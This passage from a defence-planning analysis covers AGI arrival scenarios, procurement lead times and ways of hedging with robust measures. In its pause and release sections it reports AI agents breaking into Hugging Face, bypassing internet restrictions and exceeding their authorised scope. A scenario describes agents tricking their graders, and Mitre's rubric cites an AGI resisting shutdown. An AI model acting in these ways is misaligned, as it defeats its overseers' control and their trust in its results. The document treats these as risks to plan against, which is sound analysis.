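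A plan that works in one scenario may fail in another. A ministry that prepared only for the scenario in *AI 2027* might cancel long programmes that it would need if AGI came in 2045. Planners can compare several scenarios to see which measures depend on when AGI arrives.

Sets of scenarios have drawbacks too. Readers may treat whichever scenario looks most moderate as the forecast. Sets are also slow to produce. CFG took eight months to write its set and had to revise the stories as it went, partly because Chinese developers released competitive models.

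It makes sense to use a set of scenarios to choose measures, and to write up one of them in detail for exercises. The most useful one to write up is probably the one current plans handle worst.

### Deliberate delay

The date of AGI depends on people's choices as well as on what is technically possible. In 2026, AI companies stopped some of their work several times.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises.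 In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

The August pauses were far too short to move AGI from one scenario to another. If capabilities double every 122 days, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling. Moving AGI from mid-2027 to the start of 2029 would take a delay of a year and a half, nearly forty times as long. A pause at one company delays AGI's arrival only if no competitor reaches AGI first. In November, after all these pauses, forecasters at the AI Futures Project still moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

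The pauses show that an alarming incident can make a leading company stop for a while. A longer slowdown would need its competitors to stop as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Neither Anthropic's commitment nor the accord appears to limit how fast a company may develop AI.

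Governments could also impose a lasting limit. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a future in which a coordinated global ban keeps AI below AGI. They think the ban would be hard to maintain, but that this future could be prosperous and less precarious than a plateau caused by technical obstacles. For defence planners, the two plateaus differ most in how they might end. Chips and research ideas could keep accumulating during a ban, so AGI might arrive soon after it collapsed. CFG's Diplomacy scenario includes such a collapse in its Unstable Pause ending, where competition drives developers to build larger models again.

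### Delayed release

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The decision delayed public access to a capability that OpenAI already had.

Withholding a model could even speed up progress. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, partly because the model is dangerous and partly because the company wants to concentrate on its own research. Outsiders see no new product while the pace of progress inside the company triples.

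A delayed release gives planners more time to prepare for criminals who would use the public version. It gives no protection against a state that steals the model, or against the model's own agents if they escape. It also delays a ministry's use of the model. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, the US government has the leading systems first, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public gets access later still.

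### What could lead to each date

The table combines three ways AI research might go with three levels of deliberate delay, where a "slowdown" means a delay of two to five years. The results are rough judgements.

| AI research | No long slowdown | Slowdown | Lasting international limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates it and progress accelerates | early or middle | middle | late or very late |
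| Progress continues at about the recent pace | middle | middle or late | late or very late |
| Present methods stall | late or very late | late or very late | discarded |

The bottom-right combination is excluded because governments would probably not take on the burden of a worldwide limit on a technology that had stopped advancing. AGI can arrive early in only one way, but it can arrive in each later period for either technical or political reasons. A planner who sees progress slow down needs to find out which kind of reason is behind it.

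Planners can compare the scenarios using Naam's 80% horizon for OpenAI's agents on real research tasks, which was about 16 minutes in October 2026. By the end of 2027, that horizon would be about 9 hours if it doubled every 89 days, 3.4 hours at 122 days and 1.3 hours at 196 days.

### Early: AGI by the end of 2028

In this scenario, AI takes over most AI research during 2027, which speeds up progress, and nobody imposes a long slowdown. Chip deliveries continue, although a disruption late in 2027 might come too late to matter.

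One company hands its coding, and then most of its experiments, to its AI models. It keeps the best models in-house because they are dangerous to release and valuable as researchers. In 2028 it has a system that does nearly all remote work at expert level. The company's government finds out before allied governments do, and rival states try to steal the system or sabotage the company.

By the end of 2027, a defence ministry would see little of this in its own forces. Even in *AI 2027*, where the Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, procurement rules keep integration slow. The ministry's cyber staff would notice more, because attackers would be finding unknown software flaws faster than suppliers could fix them, and spies would be targeting AI companies and data centres. A developer might announce, or an ally might reveal, that AI was doing most of the developer's research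 unaided. If the developer still published the length of real tasks its agents could complete, the figure would be nine hours or more.

A binding limit on American and Chinese developers would rule this scenario out if inspectors could enforce it. A clear slowdown in progress while AI was doing most of the research would make it very unlikely. A shelved release or a pause of a few weeks would do neither. Even reaching January 2029 without an announcement wouldn't completely rule the scenario out, because a company or government might be keeping AGI secret.

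### Middle: AGI between 2029 and 2035

AGI arrives in this period if progress continues at about its recent pace, or if research accelerates but governments or companies slow it down for a few years. In the first case, AI makes researchers steadily more productive, but chip shortages and work that is hard to check prevent an intelligence explosion.

Two of the UK scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, describe what 2030 might be like on this path. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month. This isn't yet AGI as defined here, but AGI might follow a few years later.

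Armed forces would therefore spend several years with AI that was extremely useful but not fully dependable. In the Canadian workshop's Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in military systems could cause serious accidents, and an advance in detecting mobile nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence before AGI exists.

By the end of 2027, the ministry would be using AI to write code, draft documents and sort intelligence, with people checking the results. Attackers would have similar tools. Agents would be completing real tasks of roughly one to four hours. Several companies would be within months of each other in AI development. AI would still be speeding up research, but the speed-up would not be growing much.

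These signs wouldn't rule out an early arrival, since an acceleration could begin only months before AGI. AGI arriving before 2029 would rule out the middle scenario. Several years without progress on real tasks would make that scenario unlikely, unless the cause was a deliberate slowdown.

### Late: AGI between 2036 and 2050

In this scenario, current methods do not produce transformative AI, and researchers do not find better ones until the late 2030s or the 2040s. Alternatively, an international limit on AI development holds for a decade or more and then ends.

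CFG's Plateau describes the technical version. Developers run short of good data, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. The leading company stakes its strategy on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the result disappoints, investors leave, and companies turn to small, cheap models that run on phones.

In the other ending, the run succeeds, and a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. Hackers remove its safeguards by December 2027 and attack logistics networks and local governments. NATO starts running its cyber defence centre around the clock. A ministry could therefore face a severe cyber threat in 2028 even if AGI were decades away.

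Plateau has progress levelling off by late 2026, but AI was improving quickly then. A late scenario written now has to start the slowdown later. Slow Burn, from the Government Office for Science, starts it after 2028.

If the slowdown began in 2027, a ministry would see larger models bringing only small gains on unfamiliar work by the end of that year, agents still failing too often on real hour-long tasks, and investors cancelling data centres. If it began after 2028, the ministry could not distinguish this scenario from the middle one at the end of 2027. AGI by the end of 2035 would rule this scenario out. AI that could do AI research without people would make the scenario hard to believe well before then, unless governments had imposed an effective limit.

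### Very late: AGI after 2050, or never

The Canadian workshop's AI Stall scenario is the closest published account. In it, developers run into several obstacles at once, and AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026. Nobody in the scenario expects AGI to be technically possible until 2050 or later, barring sudden breakthroughs. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such a complete stall is unlikely and include it to mark the lower end of the possibilities. AGI could also arrive this late if a permanent ban worked, or if a global catastrophe stopped the research.

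In AI Stall, war still changes a great deal as armed forces adopt existing AI. Autonomous weapons become cheap and widespread, so armies have to re-equip quickly and weaker states get a chance to improve their position. Attackers gain more than defenders in cyber operations and bioterrorism because defenders are slow to adopt new tools.

At the end of 2027, a ministry could not tell this scenario from the late one, because both would have produced the same disappointing models and falling investment, or the same treaty. This uncertainty matters little for decisions in the next few years, but it matters for large, irreversible ones. A ministry that had cut its recruitment of analysts because it expected AGI to replace them would be short of experienced staff for decades.

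Only AGI arriving by 2050 would rule this scenario out for certain. If a ban caused the delay, intelligence services would have to keep looking for secret projects for as long as the ban lasted.

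## Comparing arrival dates with military lead times

Once a ministry has written its scenarios, it can check which of its measures would be working before AGI arrives in each one. This depends on lead time, the time from deciding on a measure until it works. A major American weapon takes more than 12 years on average, so one begun in January 2027 would come too late in the early and middle scenarios. Even a small project can come too late in the early scenario, because new funding normally takes at least two years to arrive.

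### How long defence measures take

The best official figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) measures the time from the start of a programme until some units have the new system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programmes that have reached that point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 still in development are expected to take 149 months.

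The average for the whole portfolio, planned dates included, is just over 12 years. GAO expects it to rise, because several programmes have delayed tests and reviews without moving the delivery dates that depend on them. The average also leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date. (The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) gets this wrong: 12 years is how long the programmes take, not how late they are.)

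The Pentagon intends programmes on its faster route, the middle tier, to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with technologies that weren't ready, and some have finished without producing anything troops could use. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technologies, reached full-rate production within five years. Five years therefore seems realistic only when the technology already works. The Pentagon also wants to assemble "kill chains" (the links between detecting a target and striking it) from commercial products within 24 months of a request, but its strategy says it has no fully funded process for doing so.

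Software can be much quicker. Under the rule in Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a programme on the Pentagon's software pathway must show that its product works for operational use within a year of first committing money, and then deliver new capabilities at least annually. The Institute for Defense Analyses thinks this rule may be stricter than its drafters intended. Developers can only design, test and field so much software in a year, and making it secure and easy to upgrade takes a lot of early work. A ministry that relies on the one-year figure should expect a small first version.

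All of this work needs funding before it can start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon's budget process typically begins more than two years before the year the money is spent. Congress then often passes the budget late, and GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) found that the Pentagon had operated under stopgap funding in all but 4 of the last 49 fiscal years. A member of a commission on budget reform told Federal News Network that stopgap funding was delaying new projects by four to six months.

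The Pentagon can fund work without waiting for the normal budget process. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* notes that it can move money between existing accounts or ask Congress for supplemental funding. A ministry hedging against the early scenario would have to use methods like these, because most or all of that scenario would pass before money arrived through the normal process.

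| Measure | Official figure | Ready if begun in January 2027 | Scenarios it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with money in hand | 1 year (a rule) | January 2028 | early, if AGI comes during 2028, and all later ones |
| Kill chain from commercial products | 2 years (a goal) | January 2029 | middle, late, very late |
| Software that needs new money | 3 years (2 for the budget, 1 for the software) | January 2030 | middle, except 2029, and later ones |
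| Middle-tier weapon programme | 5 years (an intention) | January 2032 | last four years of the middle, and later ones |
| Major weapon programme | just over 12 years (an average that includes planned dates) | early 2039 | late, from 2039, and very late |
| Secure computing site | missing | | |
| Recruiting and clearing technical staff | missing | | |
| New doctrine | missing | | |

The average for major weapons includes planned dates as well as actual ones, and the shorter figures are requirements or hopes rather than records of actual times. Reform may eventually shorten the longer lead times. The American services began overhauling their procurement policies in 2025, but in December 2026 GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* found that their plans still did not fully adopt the step-by-step development that leading companies use.

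Planners need to fill the last three rows from their own ministry's records, and ministries outside the United States should replace the other rows too. Planners should be wary of optimistic staffing estimates. Of 48 American weapon programmes, 33 reported trouble hiring and keeping people, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Weapons Acquisition Continues to Face Delays*. This suggests that recruiting a machine-learning engineer and getting them a security clearance won't be quick, though the figure doesn't measure how long that takes.

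### The lateness test

A measure is late if its lead time is longer than the time until AGI arrives. Since nobody knows the arrival date, a planner can only calculate the chance of being late. If work starts at date *s* and takes *L* years, and *F(d)* is again the probability that AGI has arrived by date *d*, then

$$P(\text{late}) = F(s + L)$$

As an example, suppose the early scenario has a 25% chance, the middle 30%, the late 25% and the very late 20%. The early figure is between the 16% to 20% from the equal mixtures calculated earlier and the 28% in Daniel Kokotajlo's older forecast. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2027 and the probability is spread evenly within each period, the cumulative probability of arrival rises by 12.5 percentage points a year until the end of 2028, about 4.3 points a year from 2029 to 2035, and about 1.7 points a year from 2036 to 2050.

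A two-year measure begun in January 2027 is ready in January 2029. The whole early period has passed by then, so the measure has a 25% chance of being late. A nine-year measure begun at the same time is ready in January 2036 and has a 55% chance of being late. The chance is 38% for the five-year middle-tier programme and 60% for the 12-year weapon.

The deadline in these figures is the arrival of the first AGI anywhere, which isn't right for every measure. A weapon meant to counter a rival army that has adopted AGI at scale can arrive later. Assuming adoption takes the rival five years, the 12-year weapon has a 46% chance of being late instead of 60%. Cyber defence may be needed sooner. If the threat comes a year before AGI, the two-year measure has a 29% chance of being late. A one-year delay in the measure has the same effect, so a planner should use the lead time the ministry usually achieves,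 not the one in the contract.

A measure with a high chance of being late can still be worth taking. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book about AI, which takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps 80% of its value. Under the weights assumed here, it would keep 62%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after this discount. A ministry would probably be wrong to cancel everything it couldn't finish by 2029.

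### Start now or wait

Whether to start now depends on how much waiting adds to the chance of being late. If the ministry begins its two-year measure in January 2029 instead of January 2027, the measure will be ready in January 2031, and the chance of being late rises by 8.6 points, from 25% to about 34%. The start date matters only if AGI arrives in 2029 or 2030, because the measure would be late for any earlier arrival and in time for any later one, whichever start date the ministry chose.

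Let *D* be the loss from being caught without the measure and *V* the value of waiting. The ministry should start now if

$$\left[F(s + w + L) - F(s + L)\right] D > V$$

where *w* is the length of the wait. With an added chance of 8.6 points, it should start now if the loss is more than about 12 times the value of waiting. The table repeats the calculation with other weights, listed in the order early, middle, late and very late.

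| Weights | Late if begun in January 2027 | Late if begun in January 2029 | Added chance | Start now if *D* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed here (25, 30, 25, 20) | 25% | 34% | 8.6 points | 11.7 × *V* |
| Equal mixture from the section on expert forecasts (16, 28, 20, 36) | 16% | 24% | 8.0 points | 12.5 × *V* |
| Kokotajlo's older forecast (28, 45, 15, 12) | 28% | 41% | 12.9 points | 7.8 × *V* |
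| Expert panel (4, 11, 25, 60) | 4% | 7% | 3.1 points | 31.8 × *V* |
| An assumed planner who expects AGI very soon (50, 20, 15, 15) | 50% | 56% | 5.7 points | 17.5 × *V* |

The planner in the last row is the most worried about early AGI but has less reason than Kokotajlo to hurry with a two-year measure, because in half of all cases it is already too late. The urgency of that measure depends on the weight given to the middle scenario. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 should look for measures that take months. With the weights assumed here, delaying a one-year measure from January 2027 to January 2028 adds 12.5 percentage points to its chance of being late, so it should start now if the loss from being late is more than 8 times the value of waiting.

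If a forecast peaks around 2030, spreading its probability evenly also makes waiting look safer than it is. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 35% chance of arrival during the next US presidential term, from January 2029 to January 2033. Half of that chance falls in the two years that matter here, so waiting adds 17.5 percentage points instead of 12.9, and the loss needs to be only 5.7 times the value of waiting.

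Two years without AGI would strengthen the case for starting, though many officials would probably conclude the opposite. Suppose the ministry waits until January 2029, AGI has not arrived, and the ministry repeats the calculation with the same weights, rescaled to exclude the early scenario. A further two-year delay would then add 11.4 points. To justify starting, the loss would need to be only about 9 times the value of waiting.

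So far the loss has been a single amount, whether the measure is a month or ten years late. This suits a plan for coping with one large cyber attack in the first weeks of AGI. For a measure that would still be useful afterwards, such as hardened communications, it is better to count a loss for each year without it, as the first section did. Delaying the two-year measure by two years adds an average of about seven months without protection, and delaying the nine-year measure by the same amount adds nearly 14 months. With a single loss, the two-year measure is more urgent, because the delay raises its chance of being late by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the nine-year measure. Planners should therefore decide which kind of loss they face before ranking their measures by urgency.

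### What waiting is worth

A ministry that waits may learn something that changes its choice, pay less for the same equipment, or avoid buying a system that AI makes obsolete.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure costs $100 million today and will cost $80 million in two years, and that there is a 10% chance the ministry will have learned by then that it doesn't need the measure. If the ministry waits, it pays $72 million on average (90% of $80 million), which is $28 million less than starting now. By the test above, the ministry should start now only if being caught without the measure would cost it more than about $330 million.

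Avoiding obsolescence may save the most money on long programmes. GAO warns that the Pentagon fixes a weapon's requirements years in advance and so risks delivering costly systems that are already out of date. On the weights assumed here, there is a 60% chance that AGI will exist before a weapon begun in 2027 with a 12-year lead time enters service. Its designers would be writing requirements in 2027 with little idea of how wars would be fought by then.

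Recent US cancellations show how much money is at stake, though GAO attributes them to development problems that the programmes could not overcome, not to AI. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development, as part of a drive to stop buying obsolete systems. The Navy cut its Constellation frigates from 20 ships to two. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling the control system for new GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. Delaying the largest commitments until the designs were stable could have reduced the losses.

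Better information is the weakest of the three reasons if the information is about AGI's date. As calculated earlier, two years without an intelligence explosion would raise an evenly split planner's confidence in Ege Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's only from 50% to 62%. Ord argues that the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest and least effective responses will be left. A ministry can learn much more in two years about whether a particular tool works, and the fastest way to learn may be to buy a few and try them.

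Planners also have to subtract the benefits they forgo by waiting from the savings. As GAO points out, every month of delay leaves troops relying on older, less capable equipment. If better network defences would prevent $30 million in damage from ordinary attacks over the next two years, that exceeds the $28 million gained by waiting, and the ministry should start now whatever it believes about AGI.

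### Small steps that shorten the wait

A ministry can often pay for a cheap first step now, such as a design or a site permit, and put off the expensive part.

In this example, a secure computing site takes four years to complete. Design, permits and an electricity agreement take the first year and a half, and construction takes the rest. These times are assumptions. The table uses the same scenario weights as before.

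| What the ministry does | Site ready | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the whole project in January 2027 | January 2031 | 34% |
| Does the design and permits by the end of 2028, then builds from January 2029 | mid-2031 | 36% |
| Does nothing until January 2029, then starts the whole project | January 2033 | 42% |

Doing the design and permits early reduces lateness by three quarters as much as starting the whole project immediately would. If they cost $5 million, doing them early is worthwhile whenever the loss from not having the site is more than about $78 million, even on the pessimistic assumption that doing so wastes the whole $5 million. The ministry can still decide in January 2029 not to build.

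For weapons, the equivalent step is to get the technology working before starting the programme. GAO wants the Pentagon to develop immature technologies separately from its rapid programmes. Officials in some programmes hadn't identified the technologies that success depended on. The Army took seven years to identify them for its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle. Leading companies, by contrast, increase their spending as a product shows progress, according to GAO.

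A small budget line can help in the same way, since it gets a project into the funding process before anyone needs the full amount. But even under the reform commission's proposals, a programme couldn't start or grow until all four relevant committees and subcommittees in Congress had passed the budget, a commission member told Federal News Network. The ministry also has to keep paying a little after these early steps to keep the option open, because permits can lapse and a computing site designed in 2027 may not suit the chips of 2031.

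### The argument from unequal costs

All these calculations depend on how large the loss is compared with the value of waiting. A common argument is that for AGI the loss will nearly always be far larger, so governments should plan for an early arrival. Sarma and colleagues at RAND make it by comparing two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and a government hasn't prepared, developers may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems may fail where failure would do serious harm, and countries with more coherent strategies may pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050 and the government began preparing in the 2020s, the government will only have paid early for technical staff, monitoring and the means to test AI systems, which are useful anyway.

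They then raise several objections, starting with opportunity cost. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. In defence, the scarcest resource may be people, because many weapon programmes are already short of staff. Moving an engineer to an AGI project leaves a gap in a programme that the ministry may need in an ordinary war.

Early rules may also do harm. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can bear but start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development that leave power with a few laboratories, and limits that severely restrict the defensive use of today's AI. These harms are easy to underrate because nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented, whereas everyone would notice an unprepared government's failure. The objection is weaker against measures that restrict nobody, such as backup communications.

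Their last objection is that the argument can justify almost any spending. The start-now test shows how. If a planner puts the loss at $1 trillion, an added chance of 8.6 points is worth $86 billion, and nearly every proposal in the building passes. The mistake is to credit each measure with preventing the whole catastrophe. Let *q* be the share of the loss that the measure would actually prevent. The test then becomes

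$$\left[F(s + w + L) - F(s + L)\right] q\,D > V$$

If the measure would prevent a thousandth of the loss, starting now is worth $86 million, which a finance ministry can compare with other uses of the money. The shares claimed for different measures cannot add up to more than one. Nobody can estimate the share *q* well for an unprecedented event, but a sponsor who has to name a figure must at least explain what the measure would do when the event happens.

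Sarma and colleagues still want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines in one area, building the capacity to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, because being surprised by such an ability would do far more harm than building that capacity too soon. This argument is convincing because testing is cheap compared with a weapon programme and is also useful for today's models. It is much weaker for a weapon that takes 12 years to deliver, which costs billions, would probably arrive after an early AGI anyway, and might be obsolete when it arrived.

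## Choosing measures that hold up across arrival dates

The ability to test AI systems is useful to a ministry whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045. Building it is therefore a robust measure, meaning one worth taking under all or nearly all arrival dates. Cutting the number of analysts in the expectation that AI will soon replace them makes sense only if it does, so this is a contingent measure, worth taking only under some arrival dates.

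Planners can settle much of a budget without agreeing on an arrival date by buying robust measures. They still have to decide how much of each to buy, and whether the early scenario is dangerous enough to justify some contingent measures.

### Sorting the measures

A planner sorts a measure by assuming each of the four scenarios in turn and asking whether the measure's benefit would exceed its cost. This step needs no probabilities, so people who expect very different arrival dates can do it together. The judgements below are rough.

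| Measure | Value if AGI comes early | Value if AGI comes late or never | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | can judge developers' claims in a crisis | run ordinary AI projects and make the ministry a better buyer | robust |
| Evaluation capacity | finds a dangerous ability before an attacker uses it | catches faulty tools before units rely on them | robust |
| Cyber defence | limits damage from AI-enabled attacks | stops ordinary attacks | robust |
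| Secure infrastructure | helps only if it is ready by 2028 | hosts classified data and AI of any kind | robust, except for large sites in the early scenario |
| Crash programme for advanced military AI | might stop a rival from getting far ahead | ties up money and people, and the equipment ages | contingent |
| Force cuts in expectation of AI | save wages if AI takes over the work | leave units short of experienced people | contingent |

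Sarma and colleagues list similar robust investments for governments: technical expertise, evaluation, ways of tracking AI capabilities, and forums for international coordination. These build up institutions and don't depend on a particular technical approach, so they would keep their value if AGI came from methods nobody uses today. Participants in one of RAND's crisis exercises also chose rapid AI and cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

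The force cuts are worthwhile only if AGI arrives early and the ministry also adopts it quickly.

A measure can also stop being robust as it grows. A ministry's first fifty evaluators would have enough work in any scenario, but the two-thousandth would probably be useful only if AGI were close. Sarma and colleagues want governments to fund research, infrastructure and training steadily, because stopping and restarting with each new forecast is expensive. That is a good reason to keep the core small enough for the ministry to afford even when AGI seems far away.

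### Checking a hedge for side effects

A measure that passes this test can still do harm in other ways. In his Senate testimony, Mitre offered five problems as a rubric to judge whether a defence strategy deals properly with AGI.

1. *Wonder weapons.* AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive capability, such as a cyber strike so thorough that the victim can't strike back in the same way.
2. *Systemic shifts.* The balance of power might change as armed forces adopt AGI. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.
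3. *Empowered non-experts.* AGI might guide people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. *Artificial entities.* An AGI might act independently of its operators and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. *Instability.* The race to build AGI might itself lead to war, even if the states involved have misjudged what AGI can do.

The rubric is most useful for finding hedges that reduce one problem and worsen another.

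| Measure | Helps with | May worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | wonder weapons | artificial entities, if the ministry rushes testing, and instability, if rivals fear falling behind |
| AI agents throughout the force | systemic shifts | artificial entities, because a faulty agent can reach more systems |
| Strict secrecy about AI projects | empowered non-experts, by making theft harder | instability, because rivals have to guess |
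| Evaluation capacity | empowered non-experts, artificial entities | empowered non-experts, if test materials leak |
| Hardened networks | wonder weapons, empowered non-experts, artificial entities | instability, if rivals think the ministry is preparing to attack and wants protection from retaliation |

Planners can keep a measure even if it has an entry in the last column. For example, a ministry that wants AI agents throughout the force can limit which networks each agent may enter. But the crash programme's side effects are harder to remove, because its purpose is speed.

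The five problems aren't equally serious, so it would be a mistake to count entries and pick the measure with the best score. Experts also disagree about which problem is worst. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several views in papers for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker could never test such a strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep key systems off any network. He worries more about non-experts gaining weapons of mass destruction. A planner who agrees with him should look for measures that do more than protect against wonder weapons.

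### A regret table

Suppose a ministry has to choose between three packages. It can wait, launch a crash programme, or buy a robust core (the first four measures in the sorting table) and add a few options, such as a permit for a computing site that it may never build. The table gives the total cost of each package in each scenario, counting spending and damage. All the numbers are invented.

The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the cheapest choice would have cost in the same scenario. If *C(a, s)* is the cost of choice *a* in scenario *s*, then

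$$R(a, s) = C(a, s) - \min_{b} C(b, s)$$

The regrets are in brackets.

| Choice | Early | Middle | Late | Very late | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 (60) | 40 (20) | 10 (0) | 0 (0) | 60 |
| Crash programme | 40 (0) | 30 (10) | 35 (25) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Robust core with options | 55 (15) | 20 (0) | 12 (2) | 10 (10) | 15 |

A planner who wants to limit the worst regret would choose the core, even though it's the cheapest package in only one of four scenarios.

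This result depends on how well the core works if AGI comes early. In the example, the core reduces the cost of an early arrival from 100 to 55. If it lost a little over half of that protection, so that the cost rose above 80, its regret would exceed 40 and the crash programme would be the better choice. That could happen, because many of the core's measures take years to deliver. A ministry should therefore check which parts of its core would be working by 2028. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and they want governments to start at once with whatever they can finish quickly.

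The other common method is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, calculated by multiplying each cost by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. The table uses four sets of weights from the previous section, in the order early, middle, late and very late.

| Weights | Waiting | Crash programme | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed weights (25, 30, 25, 20) | 39.5 | 35.8 | 24.8 |
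| Kokotajlo's older forecast (28, 45, 15, 12) | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.4 |
| A planner who expects AGI very soon (50, 20, 15, 15) | 59.5 | 37.3 | 34.8 |
| Expert panel (4, 11, 25, 60) | 10.9 | 37.7 | 13.4 |

The core is cheapest under three of the four sets of weights. Even a planner who gives the early scenario a 50% chance should prefer the core to the crash programme. Waiting is slightly cheaper under the expert panel's weights, but moving five percentage points from the very late scenario to the early one would make the core cheaper. That shift seems reasonable because the panel was forecasting a later stage than the first AGI.

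Minimising expected cost and minimising the greatest regret can lead to different choices. With the assumed weights, the core has the lower expected cost until its early cost reaches 99, but its greatest regret is larger than the crash programme's once that early cost is above 80. If the early cost were 90, a planner would launch the crash programme to minimise regret but not to minimise expected cost.

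Removing an option that nobody would choose can change how the others compare on regret, so a sponsor could influence the result by deciding which alternatives to list. Suppose someone removes waiting from the list because no minister would accept it. The cheapest remaining choice in the very late scenario then costs 10 instead of nothing, so the crash programme's greatest regret falls from 40 to 30. The core now loses to the crash programme if the core's early cost is above 70, not 80.

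Regret is still worth calculating because it doesn't require probabilities that nobody can justify, and it shows where a plan is most exposed. Expected cost is the better guide when the methods disagree and the planner has at least rough probabilities, because it accounts for how likely the worst case is.

### Four proposed strategies

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something close to the robust core. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with enough forces left to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces, however quickly those forces change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the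 race or slow it down.

In an earlier paper in the Perry World House collection, Mueller describes three ways a state can discourage attacks on its AI projects. It can make an attack unlikely to work (by hardening or hiding its facilities), threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something for leaving the projects alone. Threats work poorly against sabotage and cyber attacks because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Resilience doesn't depend on that proof.

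Chorev and Predd (2025) take a more pessimistic approach in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They note that the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American administration's plans. Officials had seen many of the underlying trends but had not planned for the most difficult events those trends might cause. Chorev and Predd want leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about AI, to be ready for AI-driven events this decade and to identify practical steps now. Despite the title, they don't ask readers to believe that AGI will arrive early.

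In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argues against relying on forecasts at all. He says the Pentagon chooses its major weapons based on predictions that often fail, so it must prepare for them to be wrong. The Alexander Hamilton Society's summary for students, also titled *Driving in the Dark*, describes his remedy as planning for several possible futures and favouring flexible systems that respond quickly.

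Danzig distrusts prediction but still wants the Pentagon to act on AI promptly. In ChinaTalk's interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon doesn't need a wake-up call about AI but does need to get out of bed. These positions are consistent because AI already affects cyber operations, and a ministry can act on that without predicting anything.

A fourth group thinks the fixation on AGI is itself the problem. Two analysts argued in September 2025 that the United States should concentrate on practical uses of AI, according to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025). They thought China was making steady progress and adopting AI widely, especially in robotics, while Washington and Silicon Valley were absorbed by superintelligence. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) is suspicious of the excitement partly because people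 define AGI in so many ways.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each strategy would do in the four scenarios.

| Strategy | Early | Middle | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rideout | right aim, but only the quickest measures would be ready | strong | good, though counters to particular AI weapons may age | good against ordinary attacks |
| Assume the worst | strong, if plans and legal powers are ready beforehand | strong, if staff keep the plans up to date | cheap if it stops at planning, expensive if it leads to large purchases | the same |
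| Danzig's flexibility | weak, unless flexible systems and staff already exist | strong | strong | strong, though the ministry pays for some flexibility it never uses |
| Adopt present AI first | experienced operators, but little protection against new threats | good | strong | strong |

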